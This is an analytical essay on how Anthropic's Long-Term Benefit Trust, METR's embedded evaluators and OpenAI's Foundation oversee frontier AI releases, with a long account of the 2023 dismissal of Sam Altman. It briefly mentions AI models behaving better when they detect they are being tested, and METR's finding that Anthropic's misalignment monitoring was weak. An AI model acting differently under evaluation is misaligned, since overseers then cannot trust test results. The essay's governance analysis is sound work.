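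The trustees may read Risk Reports too late, because the reports do not accompany each launch. When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not require it to show the trustees the analysis first. Regular briefings may fill this gap, since they must cover training, tests and safeguards. How much warning they give depends on their frequency, which the policy does not specify.

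The trustees also have no guaranteed access to staff complaints. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a serious safety risk. The policy does not require Anthropic to tell the trustees, who would have to ask or hear from a director.

### When the trustees must approve

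The policy gives the trustees something close to a veto in one situation. A company can defend a risky model by arguing that it adds little danger because rivals' models are just as dangerous, which Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. The rule dates from the February 2026 version of the policy, which the research group GovAI examined in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

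This could matter a lot in the power grid example. The executives might accept that the model is dangerous but argue that a rival will release a similar one in a few months, so waiting would protect nobody. The trustees could then refuse to approve the report.

There are several ways around this power. The executives write the report, so they have a lot of influence over whether marginal risk plays a "major role" in it. They could instead rely on the tests being inconclusive. The trustees also approve a periodic report, not the launch, which may have happened months earlier. And the board can change the policy, though not the charter, after only consulting the trustees.

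On 29 April 2026, the trustees also gained the power to demand an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve or reject Anthropic's choice of reviewers, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). Under the July version, reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to anyone there. They see the report with almost nothing blacked out, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Trustees who don't understand a test can therefore get help from someone who does, though that help may come too late if a launch is less than a month away.

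### Staff, money and advice

The trustees have a right to request information and resources, which could include technical advisers, but the scaling policy does not give the Trust its own technical advisers, staff or budget.

The trustees are busy people. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine runs a think tank, and Christopher Stubbs is a professor at Harvard. A right to request information is much less useful to trustees who don't know what information exists. They can ask for a test's results only after learning that somebody ran it, and executives have little reason to volunteer the results that look worst.

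Outside critics have suggested giving the Trust full-time staff who are independent of Anthropic, or having at least one trustee work full-time and talk regularly to employees and outside experts. Either would help. Ten staff would cost a few million dollars a year, which Anthropic could easily afford. The main difficulty would be keeping the staff independent if Anthropic paid them and decided what they could see.

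### The board's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, Vas Narasimhan and Christopher Liddell, according to the Reuters report carried by KSL. The Trust elected both, as well as Reed Hastings, the lead independent director. These three can see far more of the company's records than the trustees can, and they receive the reports on staff complaints.

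Neither committee member built a career in AI. Narasimhan runs a drug company, so he has experience deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell when the evidence is incomplete. Liddell has worked in corporate finance and in the Trump White House. They could ask good questions about a risk assessment, but they would depend on others to tell them whether a test of a model was sound.

The trustees can learn from the committee, as far as the directors' duty of confidentiality allows. But they should not rely on it too heavily, because they are supposed to judge how well these same directors do their jobs. If the committee missed a serious danger, its members would be unlikely to tell the trustees. Briefings from staff and outside reviewers are valuable partly because they don't pass through the directors.

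### Nine trustees in three years

Nine people have served as voting trustees since 2023.

| Trustee | Main background | Time on the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Global health | Since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | National security and technology policy | 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety research | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Global development | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zachary Robinson | Management of effective altruism charities | 2023 to January 2026 |
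| Richard Fontaine | National security | Since June 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics | Since October 2026 |

The two original trustees who knew most about dangerous AI were the first to leave. Matheny, who heads the research organization RAND, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and was the Trust's best-known safety researcher, left to lead AI safety at a US government institute. Stokel-Walker reports that in September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's Foundation, which oversees Anthropic's main rival.

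Going by these dates, the Trust has not had all five trustees since December 2023. It had only three for more than a year after Christiano left, and again for most of the first half of 2026. With three trustees, any two who agree can elect or remove directors.

When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it listed AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise. The cover of its October 2026 registration statement kept AI safety first, followed by national security, public policy and social enterprise. Fontaine, Bernanke and Shah cover the last three fields well, but none of the four trustees in office at the end of October had made a career in AI safety.

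### Broader judgment or missing expertise

Anthropic explains the Trust's membership by saying that AI will affect much more than technology. When Fontaine joined, the company said the membership reflected AI's likely effects on global health, international security and democratic institutions. Daniela Amodei expects Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, to help the company anticipate AI's effects on jobs and economies (Anthropic, 2026). According to Kahn, she praised Stubbs for following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field".

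There are good reasons to choose trustees with these backgrounds. The trustees' main job is to choose directors and decide whether to keep them, which calls for judgment about people and institutions. A former central banker knows what it is like to make unpopular decisions while markets are falling. Stubbs helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense. He should be able to spot weak experimental evidence.

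Trustees from outside AI can still be concerned about its risks. Bernanke recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity.

Mowshowitz, though, sees the trustees as a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Evidence about AI models can mislead even a careful scientist who is new to the field, since a model may behave better because it has detected that someone is testing it. Anthropic stresses in its policy that outside reviewers should know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead. The trustees have to approve those reviewers, although no trustee has done such work.

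The lack of a specialist has become a bigger problem as the trustees' role has grown. In 2023 they were initially going to elect one director, and two of them knew the field well. Since February 2026 they may have to decide whether to accept a technical argument that a dangerous model adds little risk. Outside reviewers can help, but a trustee with the right background would know sooner when to call them in. The trustees could easily add a specialist by filling the vacant fifth seat.

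### A trustee who became an executive

On 4 August 2026 Anthropic named Tino Cuéllar, one of its own trustees, as its first chief global affairs officer (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). Cuéllar had been a justice of the California Supreme Court and president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The appointment came while Anthropic was dealing with a Pentagon blacklist and disputes over export controls (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*). By late September Pho (2026), in *Who is Tino Cuéllar*, was describing him as the company's "global face".

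He had been a trustee for just over six months. When he joined in January, Anthropic (2026) said he would leave Carnegie in July and return to Stanford to lead two academic programs. The executive job was therefore a change of plan, and he and the company presumably discussed it while he was still on the Trust.

There is no public evidence that Cuéllar went easy on Anthropic, and he may have decided that he could do more good inside the company. But the Trust is supposed to consist of people with nothing to gain from pleasing management. Trustees receive no shares, while senior executives usually receive many. A trustee who hopes for an executive job therefore has a financial reason to stay on good terms with the people who could offer it, and the other trustees have now seen one of their colleagues get such an offer. Until Bernanke joined in July, Cuéllar held one of only three votes on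 the Trust.

Many institutions handle this problem with a cooling-off rule, which makes people wait before joining an organization they have overseen. Cuéllar evidently did not have to wait, because Kahn reports that his old position became vacant in August, the month he was appointed to his new one. Either no such rule existed, it did not cover this move, or someone waived it. Such a rule would most naturally appear in the Trust Agreement, which Rijo lists as Exhibit 99.1 to the October filing.

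American law is stricter with accountants. An accounting firm generally may not audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year. A similar rule for trustees might put off some good candidates, who would have to give up a possible job for a part-time post. But trustees are well paid, and waiting a year would do little harm to people with careers like these. The rule would also protect future trustees from the suspicion that they were using the post to get a job at the company.

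Stubbs's appointment raises a milder question about his ties to Harvard, an Anthropic customer. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he had helped Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences get access to AI models, including Claude. He stepped down as its senior AI adviser less than three weeks before Anthropic announced his appointment, but remains on its committee on generative AI. Harvard can hardly be an important source of revenue for Anthropic, and Stubbs does not profit from its purchases. He would still do well to stay out of Harvard's decisions about which company's models to buy.

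### What the trustees have done

The trustees' best-documented work is electing four directors and, since 2025, four new trustees. All four directors were experienced executives, which fits the view that the trustees have mostly sought good corporate governance. There is no public sign that they have ever removed a director.

The trustees also have a small public platform, a commentary from the Trust at the end of Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report. If the company includes one every year, worried trustees could use it to warn readers, though only in a document that Anthropic publishes.

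There is much less evidence about the trustees' influence on models. They reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of Mythos Preview, its model with strong hacking abilities. If so, they supported a decision that gave up revenue for safety, which is what the Trust is for. But "encouraged" could mean that they changed the executives' minds or that they approved of an existing plan. Anthropic cites the limited release as an example of its own leaders' restraint, so it is at least as likely that the trustees approved of an existing plan.

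**The February 2026 policy change** is a harder test, because it loosened a safety commitment. Earlier versions of the scaling policy committed Anthropic to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what its competitors did, and many people understood this as a promise to pause if necessary. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in certain cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate.

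The push for the change came from inside the company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the drafting takes "significant responsibility" for the change and says they argued for it for about a year. The current policy requires the board to consult the Trust before changing the rules. If the same requirement applied in February, the board consulted a Trust of three people, none of whom specialized in AI safety. Bahl and Robinson had just left, and Cuéllar had joined five weeks earlier. Any advice the trustees gave is not public.

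The trustees may still have gained something from the rewrite. It required their approval for Risk Reports that depend heavily on marginal risk, and nine weeks later they received the power to demand outside reviews. They might have asked for these powers in return for accepting looser commitments, or the company might have offered the powers to reassure its critics.

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted this. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, so the decision was a mild surprise. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only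 two or three days.

Whether the trustees had any part in the delay is unknown. They could have pressed for it privately, and the directors they elected could have supported it, but a chief executive who wanted to slow down would not have needed either. Anthropic could settle some of these questions without revealing trade secrets by publishing each year how many outside reviews the trustees requested, how many Risk Reports they approved or refused, and whether they objected to a policy change.

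### Evaluators and auditors

Outside evaluators could give the trustees technical evidence that doesn't come from management, which is what the trustees most lack. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

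Days after Anthropic announced the new access, METR published a review that the trustees should want to read. It examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to be very dangerous. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Mowshowitz covers both the search for embedded evaluators and METR's criticism of the risk report in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

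The trustees can read that review like anyone else. But METR also saw examples that were left out of the public version, and these led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The trustees' right to request information should let them see those examples and learn why METR was more worried than it could explain in public, unless Anthropic can justify a refusal.

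The scaling policy doesn't require METR or any other reviewer to brief the trustees. Regular meetings between METR and the trustees, without executives present, would be more useful than another written report. METR's staff could tell the trustees which documents to ask for, and the trustees could raise METR's concerns with directors who depend on the trustees for their jobs.

Outside audits may soon provide another source of information. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic and five other companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 to carry out a voluntary accord they signed with the White House in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

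These auditors could check whether Anthropic follows its own procedures, for instance whether it tests each model as promised and investigates complaints from staff. They are less likely to say whether a particular model is safe enough to sell. Auditors usually report to a company's board or one of its committees, so their findings would probably reach the directors Narasimhan and Liddell before the trustees Shah and Bernanke. Anthropic could send the findings to the trustees at the same time.

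### The charge that Anthropic is unsafe

On 18 November 2026, the day before trading in Anthropic's shares began, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

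The number of signatures is weak evidence about the Trust, especially since the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The specific accusations are better evidence. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic puts self-improving AI at the core of its business plan and warns that without it the company will lose to its rivals. The organizers also cited the February decision to drop the unilateral commitments to pause.

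Anthropic had already defended that decision in the policy, arguing that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is reasonable, but almost any competing company could use it to justify almost any release. It therefore matters that the trustees must approve Risk Reports that depend on comparisons with rivals.

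The Trust prevented neither of the things the signatories complained about. The trustees may not have wanted to, since a person can care about catastrophic risks and still agree with Anthropic that pausing alone would make things worse. To show that the Trust restrains the company, its defenders would need a case in which the trustees or their directors made the executives delay something they wanted to do, and no such case is public.

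## OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four members of OpenAI's board, three outside directors and the company's chief scientist, dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They had the legal power to do so, but within four days they had agreed to take him back. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, have never had a public confrontation with their company's executives.

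### A board with no shareholders

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. In 2019 it needed far more money, so it created a for-profit subsidiary in which investors and employees could hold equity. The subsidiary capped investors' returns at no more than 100 times their investment. OpenAI advised them to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation", according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*.

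The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. A nonprofit has no owners, so investors could not elect or remove its directors. The directors owed their duties to the nonprofit's purpose of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits humanity. Typically, only another director or a state attorney general can sue if directors breach these duties. The directors were therefore better protected than Anthropic's trustees, whom a large enough majority of stockholders can override.

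OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. According to OpenAI (2023), the independent directors held no equity in the company.

### From Friday to Tuesday

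On Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired and that an announcement was coming, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. The board said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He quit the same day, and three others then left, including the research director Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

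Microsoft, which had agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI that January, began preparing for a collapse. Within 24 hours it had done the legal work for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman, Brockman and much of the staff. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that the company expected this to cost nearly $25 billion.

Murati spent the weekend trying to get Altman reinstated. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman and offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's employees.

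On Monday the staff circulated a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed it. Murati's signature came first, and Sutskever signed too.

Late on Tuesday the board agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, became a director.

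### What worried the directors

A review commissioned by OpenAI's new directors attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, as Stokel-Walker notes, and not to AI safety, which many people had assumed was the reason. Testimony in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which Musk lost, suggests that the two issues were hard to separate.

The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley described "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies and resistance to oversight. She said the nonprofit structure could work only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them. Sutskever said he had spent months collecting evidence of deception and poor management.

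Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she also said he had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. If she is right, this concerned safety as well as honesty, because directors who don't run the company depend on its executives to tell them whether a model has had its safety review.

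*Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports Altman's testimony that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board". Musk's lawyers chose the witnesses against Altman to help their case, and Musk's claims did not depend on whether the dismissal was justified. Still, Murati and Sutskever had both wanted Altman to return in 2023, so their criticism is harder to attribute to an old grudge.

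David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing its mission. He added that the board should not tolerate a skipped safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour, and he assumed its account of the facts was true. But his general point about a board's powers is conventional, and nobody used the courts to stop OpenAI's directors from dismissing Altman.

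### Why legal power was not enough

The directors could have refused to give way, but they would then have controlled a company with few employees while Altman built a similar one inside Microsoft with no nonprofit overseeing it. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the directors as they considered how best to serve the nonprofit's purpose, according to California Insider.

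An employee who resigns in protest normally gives up a salary and colleagues, and the company soon finds a replacement. At OpenAI, nearly everyone threatened to leave for the same employer, which had promised to hire them. California law also voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Signing the letter therefore carried little risk, and each signature lowered the risk for the next person.

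Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computers, and Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off. Microsoft depended on OpenAI too. GeekWire reports that it had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams, and that Nadella called the investment a "one-way door". Microsoft needed OpenAI's researchers to keep working, whether or not the board stayed. Nadella may well not have needed to demand Altman's reinstatement, and he denied doing so.

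He also said he could not get specific reasons from the directors, according to Courthouse News, and he described their handling of the crisis as "amateur city". Employees had little more information, and had to weigh one sentence about candor against the likely loss of their leader and possibly their company.

Many employees also stood to lose a lot of money. OpenAI was arranging for outside investors to buy shares from its staff, who had had few chances to sell. After the dismissal, investors began pulling out and considered valuing the company's equity at zero, according to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter. After Altman returned, the sale went ahead in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

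Employees may also have signed for reasons other than money, such as liking Altman, distrusting the board or believing that the mission needed a functioning company. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Fear of such a collapse could have motivated even employees who owned no shares.

### The theory of amoral drift

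The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies tend to lose their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers $10 a share above the market price for a clean company and plans to raise its profits by polluting. Someone with 1,000 of its billion shares gains $10,000 by selling, and refusing would almost certainly not stop the deal, so even shareholders who dislike pollution may sell. Directors who foresee this may make the company pollute before any bid arrives, to keep the share price up and bidders away.

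Within weeks of the crisis, the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita drew five lessons from it in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). One was that a company serious about its social purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives", as quoted by Board Agenda (2023). Another was that even a creative structure will struggle to contain the profit motive. Tallarita (2024) warned policymakers that relying on AI companies to regulate themselves could be a fatal mistake.

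*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI had protected its board from shareholders, but that the threat came from employees and Microsoft, which it calls "superstakeholders". Like investors, they had a share in future profits, but they also provided skills and computers that the company could not quickly replace. Equity also gave employees a reason to gamble on risky products. With only a salary, they would gain little if such a product made the company much more valuable, and might lose their jobs if it failed.

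This theory fits the events better than an explanation based on shareholders, who could not vote the directors out. But the chapter describes its account of what happened as speculation, and the staff's revolt is weak evidence of drift toward profit in particular. Employees of a charity might also revolt if its board abruptly fired a popular leader and would not say why. The theory would have more support if staff had known the board's reasons, accepted that they were serious and chosen the money anyway.

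The chapter proposes paying staff partly in shares whose number depends on whether the company meets safety goals, with an outside body such as Anthropic's Trust judging the results. But such awards usually pay out after about three years, and some dangers may take much longer to appear. Another proposal is to sell bonds that investors forgive if the company keeps its social promises, and use the cash to pay staff and suppliers. Few investors may want such bonds, especially in the quantities an AI company needs.

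### The case that the board bungled it

Other commentators think the directors might have won if they had handled the dismissal better. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) points out that an explanation based on safety would have addressed the core of OpenAI's mission. Charan, in *The Real Lessons of OpenAI Are About Talent*, blames "a failure of governance, of imagination, of humility", but also thinks companies have become dangerously dependent on a few experts.

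The choice of Murati is good evidence for this view. The directors said they had the "utmost confidence" in her but lost her support within two days. They had evidently not made sure that she would defend the decision before putting her in charge. They also had no arrangement with Microsoft, the one company that could both employ the staff and keep the computers running.

A fuller explanation may not have saved the board. Murati had reported problems with Altman, and Sutskever had assembled much of the case against him, yet both signed the employees' letter. If the people who knew the evidence best decided that keeping the company together mattered more, many of their colleagues would probably have agreed. A good explanation on the first day might still have reduced the number of signatures from 700 to 400, and Microsoft would have found it harder to rebuild OpenAI with half its staff.

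Fried and Reiter object to the power itself, arguing that OpenAI's directors did too much and may have made the company less safe, whereas most critics worry that mission guardians will do too little. The new board lacked "the same kind of safety experience", according to Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee who testified at the trial. By the end of 2024, she had left and OpenAI was closing two teams that worked on the risks of advanced AI. Murati and Sutskever founded rival companies, neither of which has mission guardians, according to Gioino.

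The dismissal cannot explain all of those later losses, since Campbell had seen OpenAI shift from research toward products over several years. But the directors ended up with less influence than they started with. Giving outsiders the power to dismiss a chief executive is of limited use if they cannot keep the company running afterward.

### How a listing changes the pressures

OpenAI was a private company during the crisis. If its shares had been publicly traded, stock market rules and the share price would have changed each of the pressures on its board, though not always for the worse.

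Employees of a listed company can sell their shares without a special sale. Once they have sold some and diversified their savings, a boardroom dispute threatens less of their wealth, but rich employees can also afford to quit. Anthropic's staff could sell only a tenth of their holdings on the first day, so for now most still have their wealth tied up in one company.

A listing also makes it more expensive for a rival to hire away a company's entire staff. One percent of Anthropic's stock was worth about $12 billion at the closing price on 20 November. The rival would probably have to match the shares that employees would forfeit by leaving, though not those they already own outright.

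In 2023 OpenAI's employees heard that their shares might be worth nothing. If the shares had been publicly traded, employees would have had a better estimate of their value, and a 20 percent fall would have been much less frightening than a rumor that the shares were worthless. They could also have seen, every few seconds, how much the board's decision was costing. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on their second day of trading, more than 8 percent below the previous close, according to Zinner, even though there was no dispute over the company's leadership.

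A listed American company must report a chief executive's departure to the SEC within four business days. Had OpenAI been listed, its deadline would have been 24 November, because of Thanksgiving, three days after the board agreed to take Altman back. The rule doesn't require a company to explain why it dismissed an executive. 中国企业家杂志 reports that Nvidia gave no reason when Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026.

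Listed companies also generally cannot give important information to selected investors unless those investors agree to keep it confidential. A board could still explain its decision privately to a partner such as Microsoft, but it would need to have a confidentiality agreement ready.

Securities suits give directors a further reason to say little. If they announce that the chief executive misled them about safety tests, shareholders may ask whether the company's earlier safety statements were also false, and the announcement becomes evidence in a lawsuit. Lawyers would probably recommend a sentence much like the one that failed to persuade OpenAI's staff. This is perhaps the most harmful effect of going public for a board that dismisses a chief executive, because the board needs employees' support within hours, while a lawsuit may take years.

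### If the Trust's directors dismissed a founder

Suppose Anthropic's board decides it can no longer trust its chief executive, one of the seven founders, to report test results accurately. The four directors elected by the Trust can dismiss him if they all agree.

The founders cannot reinstate him with their 50.1 percent of the general vote, but they can keep him on the board, where he would continue to receive information and argue his case. They could also campaign to abolish the Trust. Under the arrangement Fried and Reiter describe, a supermajority of stockholders that ends the Trust can also remove the directors it appointed.

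OpenAI's employees had no vote, so they had to threaten a mass resignation that would have destroyed the company. Anthropic's employees can vote through their Class E shares. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, a staff as united as OpenAI's could help reverse a similar dismissal without anyone resigning. That would be safer for investors, and probably for the company's safety research, than a mass departure. It would also mean that directors could be overruled under the company's own rules as well as forced to back down by outside pressure.

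The directors' best chance would be a split among the founders. The chief executive needs the support of three of the other six to use the whole 50.1 percent against the board. If four founders support the dismissal, he has almost no formal way to undo it. The directors would therefore want to show some of the founders their evidence before the vote, at the risk that one of those founders warns him.

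They would also need a temporary replacement who knows and accepts the reasons for the dismissal. Several obvious internal candidates are founders, including Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister. Reed Hastings, whom the Trust elected to the board, ran Netflix for many years and could reassure investors for a few months, but Anthropic's researchers might not follow him.

Amazon or Google could offer to hire Anthropic's staff, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's, since both have AI laboratories and large amounts of computing power. Anthropic is less exposed to either than OpenAI was to Microsoft, because it buys computing power from both. Each would also damage its own investment by hiring the staff away, and Google's stake alone was worth about $158 billion on 20 November. But Microsoft had also invested heavily in OpenAI, and it made its offer because it thought the staff might leave anyway.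 If Anthropic's employees were about to leave, Google would have the same reason to hire them before Amazon did.

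## OpenAI's Foundation and its power to halt a release

OpenAI's nonprofit still controlled the company after its board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and reinstated him, but it nearly lost that control a year later. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the nonprofit into a minority shareholder that would run charitable projects while the business governed itself. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, examined the plan, and in May 2025 OpenAI dropped the part that would have ended the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the nonprofit's board had made this decision after consulting civic leaders and both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the decision more to "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general.

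On 28 October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. The Foundation kept control of the company but no longer manages it.

### Control without ownership

The Foundation owns two kinds of stock in the company. At the restructuring, its ordinary shares made up about 26 percent of the total and were worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation also holds OpenAI's Class N stock, which is unrelated to Anthropic's stock of the same name and carries the right to appoint every director of the company and remove any of them.

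The Foundation could sell its whole 26 percent stake and still choose the board, because that right does not depend on the ordinary shares. Only the Foundation's own board can decide to give up the Class N stock.

The Foundation's ordinary shares do help protect the directors it has chosen. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written largely by lawyers who had opposed the December 2024 plan, points out that the company's charter also lets shareholders remove directors, by a two-thirds vote and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26 percent against removal, about 90 percent of the other shares would have to vote for it. If the Foundation had sold its shares, two-thirds of the total would be enough. Even then, the Foundation would choose the replacements, and shareholders would have no power over the Foundation's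 own board, which includes the safety committee.

The Foundation's stake has probably shrunk since the restructuring. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that the stake fell to about 22.3 percent if OpenAI issued new shares for all of that money. A stake of that size was still worth about $190 billion, because the company had become more valuable. Each later sale of new shares, including any in a listing, will reduce the percentage again unless the Foundation buys some of them. These sales don't affect the Class N stock, and OpenAI had not amended the company's charter by September 2026.

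People who buy OpenAI's shares in a listing would therefore elect no directors unless the Foundation first agrees to change the rules. Ordinary shareholders at Anthropic do vote on three of the seven board seats, although the founders can outvote them.

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the state's terms in 28 clauses agreed between Attorney General Rob Bonta and the nonprofit. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set nearly identical conditions. A lawyer at OpenAI's commercial business signed the California agreement for the nonprofit, a small sign of how closely the two organizations work together.

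Under clause 8, when the company's directors deal with safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation. If a new model might help someone attack a power grid, OpenAI's directors may not weigh the lost sales against the danger, as Anthropic's directors may. The rule is in the company's charter, so a new board cannot simply drop it.

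The rule has a weakness, though, because directors can still raise financial concerns as arguments about the mission. A director could sincerely believe that AI will benefit humanity only if OpenAI keeps earning money and stays ahead of less careful rivals. The minutes of a board meeting where directors argued this way might look much like those of an ordinary board. It is also unclear which decisions count as safety and security, and Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying.

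Clauses 9 to 11 concern the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. A separate contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, told the Associated Press that it covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not just existential ones (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defined the committee's authority.

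**Some changes need approval or notice.** The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets, issue more Class N stock or create most other kinds of stock that vote for directors. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, a cut in its Class N rights or a move out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the plan. The notice requirement does not give the attorney general a veto, but it allows enough time to prepare a lawsuit.

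The boards of the Foundation and the company must differ slightly. The chair of the committee may not be a director of the company, and within a year of the restructuring at least one other Foundation director had to serve only on the Foundation's board. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer provides this training with outside lawyers, so a company employee helps teach directors when the company's interests should come second.

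The agreement has no end date and ends only if both sides consent in writing. OpenAI therefore cannot end it alone, but a future attorney general could agree to release the company.

Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Since the parties are the attorney general and OpenAI, members of the public probably cannot enforce the terms. In Delaware the attorney general represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit, in this case "all of humanity". Not For Private Gain says the attorneys general could step in if the committee released a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

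Shareholders might also enforce the mission rule, because it is in the company's charter. Tyler Whitmer, one of the lawyers behind Not For Private Gain, expects such a suit to have a better chance than an ordinary claim that a PBC neglected its mission, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast *OpenAI*, recorded in November 2025. A listing could make OpenAI's safety rule easier to enforce, because shareholders would then need only $2 million of stock to sue.

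### From a test result to a launch

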